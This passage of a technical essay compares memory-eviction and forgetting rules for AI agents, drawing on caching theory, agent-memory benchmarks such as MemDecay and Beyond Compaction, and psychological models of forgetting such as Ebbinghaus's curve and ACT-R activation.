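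| Eviction rule | Agent answers from its newest record | Agent answers from its most recently or most often used record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIFO | Deletes the lamp, then the living room | Deletes the lamp, then the living room |
| LRU | Deletes the lamp, then the living room | Deletes the lamp, then the kitchen |
| LFU | Deletes the kitchen, then the first new fact | Deletes the kitchen, then the first new fact |

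Under LRU, whether the agent keeps the correct record depends on how it chooses which record to answer from. An agent that relies on its newest record answers "kitchen", which refreshes that record and leaves the living room record next in line for eviction. An agent that relies on its most recently used record answers "living room", which refreshes the wrong record, and the agent then evicts the right one. FIFO avoids this problem because using a record doesn't change its place in the queue.

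Least-frequently-used (LFU) eviction usually deletes new facts first, because they start with few or no recalls. If a memory has three slots and two hold old records with high counts, those records stay and later observations replace one another in the third slot. An agent can reduce this problem by periodically halving all counts or by giving new items a grace period.

### What caching theory guarantees

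In 1966, László Belady, a computer scientist at IBM, described the best possible rule for a cache: delete the item whose next use is farthest in the future. To see why, suppose a cache deletes item X and keeps item F, although the program will use X first. Deleting F instead would save one fetch from the slow store when the program uses X. At worst, the cache would have to fetch F later. Replacing each such choice with Belady's therefore never increases the total number of fetches.

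No real cache knows the future, but Belady's rule gives a standard to measure others against. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan did this in 1985. They compared a cache that has K places and uses LRU or FIFO with a perfect one that has h places, where h is at most K. Apart from a fixed number of misses at the start, the real cache never has more than

K / (K − h + 1)

times as many misses as the perfect one. The proof cuts the sequence of requests into phases, each with K different items. Neither LRU nor FIFO fetches the same item twice within a phase, so the real cache has at most K misses per phase. Now shift each phase by one request, so that it begins just after its first request and ends with the first request of the next phase. At the beginning, the perfect cache holds the item that the program has just used and at most h − 1 others. The program then asks for K items other than the one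 it has just used, so at least K − h + 1 of them are missing.

If both caches have 128 places, the factor is 128, a bound too weak to be useful in practice. No deterministic rule can guarantee a better one, because an adversary with only 129 items can always request the one that is missing, while the perfect cache, which knows future requests, misses at most once in 128 requests. The bound is more informative when the real cache is larger than the perfect one. A real cache with 128 places has at most about twice as many misses as a perfect cache with 64.

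LFU has no such guarantee. Old items with high counts can stay in the cache after the program stops needing them, while two new items requested in turn keep evicting each other from the one remaining slot. Every request then misses, even though the cache is large enough to hold both new items.

### Why these guarantees mostly fail for agents

A cache can fetch a missing item again, so a miss delays one request and the next request for that item succeeds. An agent that deletes an observation often cannot recover it, so a single deletion can make it fail every later question about that fact. Suppose an agent can store K facts, has seen K + 1, and uses a deterministic rule to choose which one to delete. If all later questions concern the deleted fact, the agent answers none correctly, while an agent that deleted a different fact answers them all. The ratio between their numbers of correct answers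 has no limit, and Sleator and Tarjan's bound no longer applies.

Even Belady's rule can be wrong for an agent that can't observe a deleted fact again. Suppose the agent must delete either fact A or fact B. One question will need A at the next step, and ten questions will need B, starting in 20 steps. Belady's rule deletes B because its next use is farther away. That is right for a cache, which would fetch B once and then have it for all ten requests. But the agent would be able to answer the one question about A and none of the ten about B.

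A cache also detects when an item is missing, but the agent that has lost the kitchen record still finds another record about Sarah, so it answers "living room" with no sign of an error.

The theory applies better when the agent can observe the fact again. A RoomKG agent that has forgotten the lamp can walk back to the attic, and a coding agent can reread a file. But something a user said in passing may exist only in the agent's memory. A sensible rule therefore accounts for both how likely the agent is to need an item and how hard the item would be to recover or do without. Web caches have long used rules of this kind, such as Greedy-Dual-Size-Frequency from 1998, which ranks files by how often people request them, how large they are and how much work it takes to fetch them.

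### A comparison where random eviction came first

Alqithami tested six policies: FIFO, LRU, random eviction, eviction by the importance score above, a policy that summarizes related events, and a hybrid that removes stale items, summarizes, and then deletes by score. In each run, 15 simulated agents chatted, collaborated on projects, learned new facts, handled crises and reflected on their past behaviour. Each policy was tested at five memory capacities between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, with ten random seeds per capacity, for a total of 300 runs.

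The composite score is

0.25 × coherence + 0.25 × goals + 0.20 × social recall + 0.15 × privacy + 0.15 × cost efficiency

A language model rates coherence, which is how consistent an agent stays across a conversation. The goals measure is the weighted share of tasks completed. Social recall is the share of an agent's statements about other people that are correct. Cost efficiency is a combination of these three measures divided by the agent's use of tokens, time and external calls.

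The privacy measure is 1 minus the number of violations divided by the number of opportunities. An opportunity is a turn in which sensitive information is likely to come up, such as when a user asks for it or an item has passed its expiry date. Violations include revealing the information, keeping it beyond its time limit and ignoring a request to delete it. A score of 0.75 means one violation for every four opportunities.

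| Policy | Composite | Coherence | Goals | Social recall | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random eviction | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| FIFO | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Importance score | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.990 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| LRU | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0.730 |

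In the paper's abstract, the hybrid is the best policy, with a composite score of about 0.911, but in the results it comes last, with 0.589. Applying the stated weights reproduces the composite scores in the results, so these are more credible than the abstract. The paper reports no results for the summarizing policy.

Random eviction scores better than both the hybrid and the importance score on every measure except privacy, where the differences between policies are not statistically significant. Alqithami argues that those two would move up if task progress had more weight, but the figures don't support this, because random eviction would still be ahead of them. A fairer measure of social recall might change the order, since the present one gives high scores to agents that rarely mention anyone.

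I would not conclude from this that agents should forget at random.

The agents completed less than 8% of the weighted goals under all five policies. Increasing the capacity from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens made no significant difference on any of the five component measures. Alqithami attributes this to the agents retrieving only a limited amount of text for each answer, however much they had stored. But if sixteen times as much memory doesn't help, deleting items probably wasn't why the agents failed, and the test is a poor way to rank eviction rules. The sample may also be smaller than the design implies. The reported test statistics fit 15 measurements per policy, not 50, perhaps because Alqithami averaged over runs.

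### A robot that forgets what looks familiar

An agent can also use similarity to decide what to forget. A new observation that closely resembles one in memory adds little information, so the agent can usually do without it.

Plewnia, Peller-Konrad and Asfour, in *Forgetting in Robotic Episodic Long-Term Memory*, tested this on ARMAR robots, humanoid machines that do household tasks. One of them, ARMAR-6, produces several hundred gigabytes of data per hour. While a simulated robot went about its tasks, its camera also recorded 40 objects around the room. Afterwards, the robot had to say where it had last seen each object, by searching its stored images from the newest backwards. Plewnia and colleagues looked for the smallest memory with which it could still locate all of them:

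| Rule | Share of snapshots kept |
| --- | --- |
| Delete snapshots as they age | 46.60% |
| Store at most one snapshot every 200 milliseconds | 15.28% |
| Store a snapshot only if it differs enough from the latest ones (cosine distance) | 14.10% |
| Store a snapshot only if it differs enough from the latest ones (squared difference) | 12.31% |
| Compress the snapshots with a neural network, then delete similar ones | 4.62% |
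| A combination of time gap, squared difference, age and compressed similarity | 3.03% |

Unlike LFU, the 200-millisecond rule doesn't count how often the robot uses a snapshot, though Plewnia and colleagues call it "frequency-based". Deleting by age did worst, presumably because the robot had seen some objects only early on, so keeping those snapshots meant keeping all the later ones too. In tests on the real robot with 23 objects, the best combination kept 7.99% of the snapshots.

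Similarity has less of an advantage when computation is scarce. Enforcing a time gap took almost no time, while the compressed comparison took 578 seconds for a recording of about eight and a half minutes. The robot can run the comparison after finishing its tasks, but it needs room for the full recording until then.

The percentages are also best cases, because Plewnia and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the same recordings. They warn that a setting can perform very differently in other scenes. When they required a larger difference before storing a snapshot, the robot began to report wrong locations and then failed to find some objects at all. A likely reason is that a small object can move without changing much of the image, so the robot doesn't store the new snapshot and answers from the old one.

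### Dropping tokens from a model's cache

Language models can apply similar rules to the key-value cache, where each item is the stored data for one token. StreamingLLM, an influential method from 2023, uses FIFO but never evicts the first few tokens, so the cache holds those and a window of the most recent ones. It keeps the first tokens, called "attention sinks", because models direct a lot of attention to them whatever they contain, and the output becomes much worse without them. With the sinks in place, a model can write fluently for millions of tokens, but it can't use anything that has been evicted.

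H2O, short for "heavy-hitter oracle", keeps recent tokens along with those that have received the most attention so far. This is close to LFU, with attention in place of use counts. It also shares LFU's weakness of favoring older entries, since tokens that have been in the cache longer have had more time to receive attention.

Matam and Kim (2026), in *MemDecay*, compared these approaches on text of the kind that agents accumulate. Each of their 24 test texts contained four invented facts: one in the system instructions, one in the user's opening message, one in the output of a tool and one in a retrieved document. They cut the cache to a half or a quarter of its size and only then asked about the facts, so eviction was query-blind. Their own method pins the system instructions and gives every other type of text a priority that fades at its own rate unless the model attends to it again. With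 texts of about 1,700 tokens, half of the cache and Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, the results were:

| Rule | All facts recalled | Facts outside the system instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 91% | 92% |
| First and most recent tokens | 3% | 3% |
| Random tokens, plus the first and most recent | 27% | 25% |
| Most past attention | 58% | 60% |
| MemDecay | 39% | 22% |

Keeping recent tokens failed because few of the facts were in the window. With the same rule, an even smaller model had recalled 36% of the facts outside the system instructions in texts of about 450 tokens, about as many as with random eviction. So a recency rule can look much better than it is when tested on short texts.

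With pinning, MemDecay recalled 21 of the 24 facts in the system instructions at half the cache size, as many as the model did with a full cache. No other rule ever saved more than 13. For everything outside the system instructions, past attention was the better guide to what to keep. Matam and Kim's score also included attention, but it contributed 10 to 100 times less than the fading priority for old tokens, and changing the weight on attention made almost no difference.

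Using past attention to decide what to keep is slow, because fast transformer implementations never write out the attention weights. Reading them at every step raised the time per token from 26 to 70 milliseconds in one of Matam and Kim's tests. A practical system would read them only occasionally.

The type of text seems to predict how long a token stays useful. In the 3B model, attention to the system instructions took about 189 steps to halve, compared with 66 for retrieved documents and 16 for the model's own working notes. Matam and Kim also cite a 2026 study of caches shared between requests, in which the rate of reuse varied by a factor of up to 756 between types of text. LRU does not account for this difference. However, a shared cache can recompute whatever it has deleted, so a mistaken deletion there causes a delay but no loss of information.

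### Removing finished work

Deleting single tokens can leave half a fact behind, and deleting the oldest messages can remove the reason for a decision that the agent is still acting on. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, instead delete whole stretches of work, called "episodes". Their coding agent marks where each episode begins and ends, and labels it as exploration, such as reading files to find a bug, or action, such as editing the code. For each action, the agent lists the explorations that action relied on.

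When the text in the context window exceeds the limit, a program frees space without calling a language model:

1. It finds the finished episodes on which no remaining episode depends.
2. It picks the oldest action among them or, if there is none, the oldest exploration.
3. It removes the episode's content in stages, starting with reasoning and search results and ending with the whole episode, and stops as soon as the text fits.

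The program keeps an exploration until it has deleted every action that relied on it. It deletes actions first because their effects survive outside the context window. After an edit, for example, the new code is in the file, where the agent can read it again. The program never deletes the user's messages. If it can't get below the limit without deleting them, it reports the problem.

Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, in one session with a context limit of 80,000 tokens. The session processed more than 80 million tokens. The agent solved 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when it began each task with an empty context. On three other sets of tasks, the difference was at most three percentage points in either direction.

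This shows that the agent could run for a long time without getting worse. It is weaker evidence that the program kept the right things, because the agent needed nothing from earlier tasks. The comparison sessions never came near the limit, so they don't show how FIFO or another simple rule would have performed near it.

A small case study did involve tasks that built on one another. In the Linux kernel, the agent first added a function that reports on running processes and then had to make its output available as a file. The agent with dependency-aware eviction still had the relevant code in its context, while the one with ordinary summaries had only a description of the function and had to search the code again. Both finished this task but later had trouble testing the result in an emulator, and the agent with dependency-aware eviction needed human help. That agent's costs were 23% lower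 across all the projects in the case study, but each version was run only once per project, so the difference could be partly luck.

Lowering the limit to about 50,000 tokens did not measurably reduce accuracy, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent went back to code it had already examined. Caching theory describes this situation, in which deleted information can be recovered but a bad eviction wastes time. Limits above 120,000 tokens did not improve accuracy and sharply raised costs, partly because deleting something early in the text forces the servers to process everything after it again at full price.

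The method depends on the agent's labels. If the agent fails to list an exploration that an action relied on, the program may delete that exploration too early. Dependencies also record only past use, so if no action has used an exploration yet, the program can delete it once no finished actions remain, even if the agent was about to need it.

### The fact that matters once

Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy in the first conversation with an assistant, and it doesn't come up again until the user asks about an antibiotic months later. Rules that evict facts based on age or past use handle this case badly. FIFO deletes the fact because it is old, LRU because the assistant hasn't used it lately, and LFU because the assistant has never used it. All three delete it before the first use, which would have shown that it was important.

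With 128 places and 560 observations, the chance that such a fact, stored at the start, survives is zero under FIFO and LRU, 3.4% under random eviction and 22.9% under reservoir sampling. Only a pin or a good importance score makes survival likely, and both require someone to recognize the fact's importance when it arrives. An allergy is easy to recognize as important, but a door code or an odd file name may look trivial until the agent needs it.

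In Matam and Kim's tests, for example, the fact in the user's opening message was among the oldest text that MemDecay didn't pin. In the short texts, with half the cache left, MemDecay recalled it in none of 24 cases. Selecting text by past attention saved it in 11 to 20 of 24 cases, depending on the model and the length of the text, so the models had often attended to the fact before anyone asked about it.

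Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. If one question in a thousand concerns the allergy and another concerns the location of the floor lamp, forgetting either fact lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. An eviction rule designed to maximize the score will treat the two alike unless its designer gives the allergy more weight.

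## Ranking memories with models of human forgetting

FIFO ranks memories only by when the agent stored them, LRU only by when it last used them, and LFU only by how often it has used them. Human recall depends on all three factors, and psychologists have formulas for how they combine. Agent designers have borrowed these formulas, but often in a simplified form that evicts exactly the same items as FIFO or LRU.

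### How quickly people forget

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first careful measurements of forgetting, made on himself, in *Memory* (1885). He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited, and then learned them again. He measured savings, the share of the original work he did not need to repeat. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015). Dros was the only subject and spent 70 hours on it.

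| Delay | Original: time saved | Replication: repetitions saved | Power curve fitted to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 37.3% | 47.6% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 27.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 4.1% | 20.7% |

Most of the loss comes early. After an hour, Ebbinghaus had to repeat more than half of the work, but after a month he still saved a fifth of it. He summarized his results as

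savings (%) = 184 / ((log₁₀ t)^1.25 + 1.84)

with t in minutes, and called the formula only a "shorthand statement" of what he had found.

The last column of the table comes from a simpler formula, the power function 47.56 × T^−0.126 with T in hours, which Anderson and Schooler (1991) fitted to the same data in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*. Each doubling of the delay reduces the remaining savings by about 8%, whether the doubling takes an hour or a month. An exponential function, e^(−t/S), falls by the same fraction every hour. If it starts at 100% and drops to 44% after one hour, it is below 0.1% after nine hours, when Ebbinghaus's savings were still 36%. A larger S would fit the long delays better but miss the steep drop at the start.

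Wixted and Ebbesen (1991), in *On the Form of Forgetting*, tested people on words and faces, and pigeons on matching a sample after a delay. In every case, the power function fitted the data better than five alternatives, including the exponential and the logarithmic.

In *Artifactual power curves in forgetting*, Richard Anderson (not the John Anderson who worked with Schooler) and Tweney objected that averaging can create a power curve. Suppose half of a person's memories fade as e^(−t) and the other half as e^(−t/30), with t in days. Average recall falls by a third on the first day, but after a week it is falling by only about 3% a day, because the fast-fading half is gone. The average slows down like a power curve although each memory fades exponentially. In their reply, *Genuine power curves in forgetting*, Wixted and Ebbesen analysed individual subjects and found that the power function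 still fitted better than the exponential. But each subject's curve is still an average over many items, so this does not settle how individual memories fade. Murre and Dros also found that the sum of two exponentials fitted Ebbinghaus's data and three replications about as well as a power function did. The exact formula is uncertain, but forgetting clearly slows down as memories get older, and a single exponential does not capture this.

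### How much people can hold in mind

People can also hold only a limited number of items in mind at once. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller put this limit at seven, plus or minus two. The number stayed in this range even when the items carried very different amounts of information. People could repeat about nine binary digits or five words, although five words carry many more bits. Miller concluded that the limit applies to "chunks", or familiar units, and that people can hold more information by recoding it into larger chunks. Someone who learns to read three binary digits as one number from 0 to 7 can repeat a much longer string of digits.

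Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true limit is closer to four chunks. He thought Miller's higher figure included help from silent rehearsal and from grouping items on the spot. Both estimates concern something more like an agent's context window than its long-term store, and neither justifies a particular K for a machine. The distinction between chunks and bits is more useful for agents. Larger familiar units let a memory with a fixed number of places hold more, but they help a memory with a fixed number of bits only if the recoding removes redundancy.

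### Decay or interference

Forgetting curves do not explain why people forget. Decay theories hold that memories weaken because time passes. Interference theories hold that other memories make them harder to recall, and that time matters only because more happens in a longer period. Both ideas predate experiments on forgetting. Ebbinghaus wrote that some psychologists thought new images cover old ones, which survive underneath, while others thought the old images become less clear.

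In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach found evidence for interference by having two students learn nonsense syllables and then either sleep or stay awake. After eight hours, the students recalled more than half of the syllables if they had slept, but only about a tenth if they had stayed awake. In 1965 Nancy Waugh and Donald Norman read people lists of digits, at either one or four per second, and then asked which digit had followed a given one. Recall depended mainly on how many digits had come after the one they were asked to recall, and hardly at all on how many seconds had passed.

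Time and interference are hard to separate over longer periods. Sleep may strengthen memories as well as protect them from interference by new ones. In the replication by Murre and Dros, Dros learned between 23 and 33 other lists during each 31-day delay, and the number of lists was almost unrelated to his savings. But the number varied too little, and followed the date too closely, to rule out interference. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of long-term memory in AI, cites an experiment in which short-term memories weakened exponentially with delay, interference or both.

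An agent's designer must take a side in this dispute when choosing how to measure a memory's age. If an assistant measures age in hours, its memories fade during a two-week holiday, even though nothing new arrives and no space is needed. If it counts new observations instead, its memories are as strong after the holiday as before. In RoomKG the choice makes little difference, because the agent receives five or six facts at every step.

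### Why forgetting may track future need

Anderson and Schooler argue that human forgetting is close to what a well-designed memory would do. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Searching memory has a cost. If it costs C to consider an item, a successful retrieval is worth G, and the person needs this item with probability p, then considering it is worthwhile only while p × G is greater than C.
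2. The best memory therefore makes items available in order of p, which Anderson and Schooler call the need probability.
3. Past use predicts need. Information that people have used often or recently is more likely to come up again, and the odds follow regular mathematical patterns.
4. Human recall depends on past use according to the same patterns.
5. So human memory probably works as it does because the environment has this structure.

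John Anderson and Lael Schooler tested whether past use predicts future need, using three records of demands on memory: words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, words that parents said to young children, and the people who emailed Anderson over almost five years. For each record, they counted how often an item had appeared in the previous 100 days or utterances and checked whether it appeared in the next day or utterance.

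| Record | Chance of appearing next, if the item appeared in a share P of the last 100 | Exponent for time since the last appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines | 1.00 × P | 0.73 |
| Parents' speech | 0.76 × P | 0.77 |
| Email senders | 0.90 × P | 0.83 |

A word that had appeared in headlines on 52 of the last 100 days, as "Reagan" did in one such period, thus had about a 52% chance of appearing the next day. The exponents mean that each doubling of the time since an item's last appearance cut its odds of appearing by 40 to 44%. The odds followed a power function, as human recall does, and an exponential function did not fit.

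Anderson and Schooler also looked at items that had appeared exactly twice in the last 100 days or utterances. When the latest appearance was recent, items were more likely to return if their two appearances were close together. When it was long ago, items were more likely to return if their appearances were widely spaced, probably because two close mentions from long ago come from a news story that has ended. Human memory shows the same pattern. When people study something twice, close repetitions help more on a test soon afterwards, and spaced repetitions help more on a later one.

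The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon raised the main objection. An earlier version of the theory derived its predictions from a mathematical model of library loans and computer files. Simon argued that the predictions came from this model's extra assumptions, so their success did not support the claim that memory is optimal. Anderson and Schooler replied by dropping the model and measuring the environment directly, as in the table.

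The reply answers Simon's point but does not establish the causal claim. Anderson and Schooler concede that the match could be a coincidence. Human memory could also have partly caused the match, since people wrote the headlines and emails and may have returned to a subject because they remembered it.

For an agent, the optimality argument requires only that past use predicts future need in the agent's work. Its developer can check this by repeating the analysis on the agent's logs. A coding agent that reads a file twenty times while fixing a bug and then never again would produce a different pattern from the one in the headlines.

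### Activation in ACT-R

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of human thinking as a whole, which John Anderson and others developed. It combines frequency and recency in one number, the base-level activation of an item:

B = ln( Σ t^−d )

The sum runs over all past uses of the item, t is the time since each use, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Each use adds strength that fades as a power function of time.

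Suppose a memory contains three items:

| Item | Steps since each use | Sum of t^−0.5 | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| B | 25, 36, 49, 64 | 0.635 | −0.45 |
| C | Six uses, all about 400 | 0.300 | −1.20 |

An agent with room for only one item keeps A, the most recently used, under LRU and C, the most frequently used, under LFU. Under ACT-R's formula it keeps B, which is second in both recency and number of uses.

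The decay rate d sets the balance between how often and how recently a memory was used. With d = 0.1 the agent would keep C, and with d = 1 it would keep A. As d approaches 0, the formula becomes a count of uses, and as d grows, the most recent use outweighs all others.

The ranking can also change without any new uses. If the agent uses none of the three items for another eight steps, C overtakes A, because A's single use is fading quickly while C's old uses have almost stopped fading. The power function causes this. If each use faded exponentially at the same rate, every sum would shrink by the same factor at each step and the order would stay fixed until the next use.

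The exact formula requires the time of every use, which takes up memory too. A common shortcut needs only the number of uses n and the time L since the first one, and assumes that the uses are evenly spread:

B ≈ ln( n / (1 − d) ) − d × ln L

In the example this gives 0 for both A and B, so the agent could not choose between them. Alexander Petrov proposed a better approximation in 2006, which treats the latest few uses exactly and spreads out only the rest. With only the latest use treated exactly, B scores −0.41 and A scores −0.69, so the order is right again. That version needs the time of the first use, the time of the last use and the number of uses. RoomKG's memory can already record these for each fact, except that it has the time of storage instead of the time of the first use.

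A fixed d leaves out the spacing effect. If two items have the same number of uses and were last used at the same time, the formula always ranks the one with more recent earlier uses higher, even if those uses came in a burst that ended long ago. Anderson and Schooler had let d vary, so that a repetition soon after the previous one faded faster.

ACT-R keeps items with low activation but fails to retrieve them, and a suitable cue can raise their activation so that they can be retrieved again. *Human-inspired Perspectives* describes a 1969 proposal that agrees with this, which held that forgetting is often a failure of retrieval rather than a loss from storage. If an agent uses activation to choose which items to delete, a later cue cannot recover them.

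### Soar deletes what it can rebuild

Soar, another cognitive architecture, does use base-level activation to decide what to delete, but with a safeguard that Nate Derbinsky and John Laird described in 2012. It removes a fact from working memory only if the fact's activation is below a threshold and long-term semantic memory still contains the fact. It can also delete rules it learned by reasoning through a problem, since it could work them out again. But it keeps any rule whose value it has since adjusted in response to rewards, because it would have to repeat the experience to recover the adjusted value.

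Activation only falls between uses, so Soar can calculate at each use when an item will cross the threshold and ignore the item until then. With d = 0.5 and a threshold of −2, an item used once lasts 55 steps. An item used n times in quick succession lasts about n² times as long, or about 870 steps for four uses.

Derbinsky and Laird tested the policy on a simulated robot that explored a building and on agents that learned a dice game. In both tasks, forgetting reduced the amount of stored knowledge and helped the agents stay fast over long runs while remaining competent. The safeguard probably explains much of this, because deleting a fact too early delays the robot only slightly, as with a computer cache. The tests therefore support using activation to decide which facts to keep quickly accessible, but they are much weaker evidence that activation is a safe basis for deleting the only copy.

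### What language-model agents borrowed

*Generative Agents* (2023) brought recency weighting to language-model agents. It describes a simulated village whose inhabitants each keep a complete list of their experiences. Before an agent acts, a program scores every memory as

score = recency + importance + relevance

and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it creates the memory, with 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation.

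This score selects memories to retrieve and doesn't delete any, and its relevance term works only because the program already has the current situation as input. The exponential curve makes little difference over short periods, because the program rescales each of the three numbers to run from 0 to 1. If the agent's least recently retrieved memory was last retrieved 48 hours ago, one from 24 hours ago gets a recency of 0.47, whereas a straight line would give 0.50. Social simulations still use this kind of score. For example, the agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) retrieve memories by a weighted score, with importance ratings from a language model.

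Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, applied a forgetting curve to the store itself. Each memory has a retention of

R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since its last recall and S its strength. S starts at 1, and every recall adds 1 to it and resets t to zero. Ranking memories by R is the same as ranking them by t/S, the time since last use divided by the number of uses, if the first mention counts as a use. For the three items above, t/S is 4 for A, 6.25 for B and about 67 for C, so this rule keeps A where ACT-R keeps B.

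Zhong and colleagues credit the exponential formula to Ebbinghaus, although his formula was logarithmic and his data rule out a simple exponential. They call their model "highly simplified" and intended it mainly to make a companion chatbot seem more natural. Their quantitative test used 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversations. It compared chatbots built on different language models, not different rules for forgetting.

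Newer systems calculate the strength S from more signals. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a memory system for coding agents, S grows with the logarithm of the number of accesses, importance, the number of confirmations and emotional weight. Memories from untrusted sources fade up to three times as fast. As R falls, the system is designed to store the memory's embedding (the list of numbers it uses for searching) at lower precision, from 32 bits per number down to 2. At R = 0.05, it counts the memory as forgotten.

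Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days:

| Use of the fact | Strength S (hours) | Half-life | Time until R = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every day | 11.28 | 7.8 hours | 34 hours |
| Every three days | 6.67 | 4.6 hours | 20 hours |
| Only on the first day | 1.69 | 1.2 hours | 5 hours |

The last column follows from the formula, since R reaches 0.05 after about 3 × S. With these settings, a fact that a developer has needed every day for a month would count as forgotten before the end of a weekend off. A fact used every three days would fall below the threshold long before its next use, so the simulation presumably did not delete facts as soon as they crossed it.

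Bhardwaj emphasizes that the most-used facts in a simulation ended up 6.7 times as strong as the unused ones. A large difference was certain, because the simulation assigned the most-used facts more accesses, higher importance and more confirmations, and the formula for strength adds these up. This difference does not show that the agent answers better. On part of LoCoMo, the system scored 70.4%, while the previous version, which had no forgetting curve, scored 74.8%. The new version also searches differently, so the drop is not evidence against forgetting.

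Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, combined decay with importance under a hard limit. They worked with 443,902 records from a customer-service assistant of China Mobile, a telephone company, and allowed the memory to hold 70% of them. The score that decides what to delete is

0.4 × content quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × temporal relevance + 0.1 × security

where temporal relevance is e^(−λt) times the frequency of use, and dangerous content gets −10 points for security.

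| Type of record | Share kept |
| --- | --- |
| Important | 70.4% |
| General (generic or low-quality) | 99.99% |
| Sensitive | 54.1% |
| Dangerous | 0% |

The policy removed all of the dangerous content, but it also deleted three in ten important records and kept nearly every low-quality one. A second sample, from 31 provinces, gave almost the same result. Gu and colleagues describe the loss of important records as a trade-off for efficiency, but that does not explain why the low-quality records survived. Decay can hardly be the cause, because temporal relevance adds at most 0.4 points to the score, while quality and business value together can add 2.1. Either the categories in the table do not match the scores, or the program did not apply the formula as published. The comparison system had no memory limit, so the study does not show whether FIFO or LRU would have kept more of the important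 records.

### When the shape of the curve matters

When an agent with a hard limit of K items must delete one, it can score each item by age alone, with the score falling as age increases, and delete the item with the lowest score. This always deletes the oldest item. The score can be e^(−t), t^−0.5 or the logarithmic formula of Ebbinghaus, because any decreasing function puts the same ages in the same order. The policy is therefore equivalent to FIFO if age means time since storage, or LRU if it means time since last use.

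The shape of the forgetting curve can matter if the agent deletes items whose score falls below a threshold, even when there is still room. With a threshold of 5%, items scored by e^(−t), with t in days, last three days, while items scored by the power curve for Ebbinghaus's savings would last more than 6,000 years. But if all items follow the same curve, the threshold is equivalent to a time limit, which a designer could set directly without a model of forgetting. The shape also matters if the agent deletes items at random and uses the curve as the probability that each one survives.

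A second signal gives the shape a larger role, because the curve then decides how much age counts against it. Suppose the score is importance plus recency, and the agent has to choose between a newer item and a more important one:

| Item | Importance | Age | Score with recency e^(−t/10) | Score with recency (1 + t)^−0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer | 0.5 | 5 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| More important | 0.8 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

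The agent keeps the newer item if it uses the exponential curve and the more important one if it uses the power curve. A count of uses can have the same effect, as in ACT-R, where the order of items A and C changed with time alone. The better curve depends on how the need for a memory declines with age in the agent's own work, and human forgetting provides at most a first guess.

In 2026, Lia and Mazumder compared two ways of scoring memories without a second signal. They scored each part of a long conversation either by plain recency, 1 / (1 + age), or by an exponential decay modelled on MemoryBank. They then measured how often a part that later questions depended on scored higher than a part that no question needed. Random scores would achieve 0.5.

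| Rule | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recency | 0.527 | 0.478 |
| MemoryBank-style decay | 0.527 | 0.478 |

The results had to be identical because the conversations include no record of which parts an agent recalled, so S was the same for every part and the decay depended only on age. This therefore does not test MemoryBank as Zhong and colleagues designed it, in which recalling a memory strengthens it.

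In these figures, a memory's age was almost useless for predicting whether a question would need it, and on LoCoMo it was slightly worse than chance. In the headlines and emails, by contrast, recent items were much more likely to return. The benchmarks may differ because people wrote their questions about the whole of a finished conversation, while a real user may ask mostly about the past few days.

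## Merging single events into general knowledge

When an agent cannot tell which records it will need to answer later questions, it can merge several that repeat a pattern into a single general fact instead of deleting one. This frees space and lets the agent answer questions about things it has never observed. But the agent loses the individual events, and one mistaken general fact can cause many wrong answers.

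### From events to a general fact

Suppose an agent has stored four events:

| Event | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Ann's laptop is on the desk | 3 |
| Ben's laptop is on the desk | 9 |
| Carla's laptop is on the desk | 14 |
| Dan's laptop is on the sofa | 17 |

It consolidates them in four steps:

1. It looks for records with the same kind of object in the same place, which here are the first three.
2. It removes the details in which they differ, namely the owners and the times.
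3. It stores what is left once, with a count called the strength: laptops are on desks, strength 3.
4. It deletes the three original records.

The memory now holds two records, so two places are free. Dan's laptop stays as an event because it doesn't fit the pattern. When asked where someone's laptop is, the agent first looks for an event about that person and uses the general fact only if it finds none. It still answers "sofa" for Dan and "desk" for Ann, Ben and Carla. It also answers "desk" for Emma, whose laptop it has never seen, which is right if she follows the pattern.

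But the agent can no longer recall when it saw Ann's laptop, or whose laptops it has seen. It can't tell that it had evidence about Ann but is only guessing about Emma. The strength doesn't help, because it counts the laptops on desks but not the laptops elsewhere.

Merging does not always save space. Suppose that N people own one object each, that the agent needs R general facts to cover all kinds of object, and that a share u of the people follow the pattern. Storing every event takes N places. Storing the general facts and the exceptions takes

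R + (1 − u) × N

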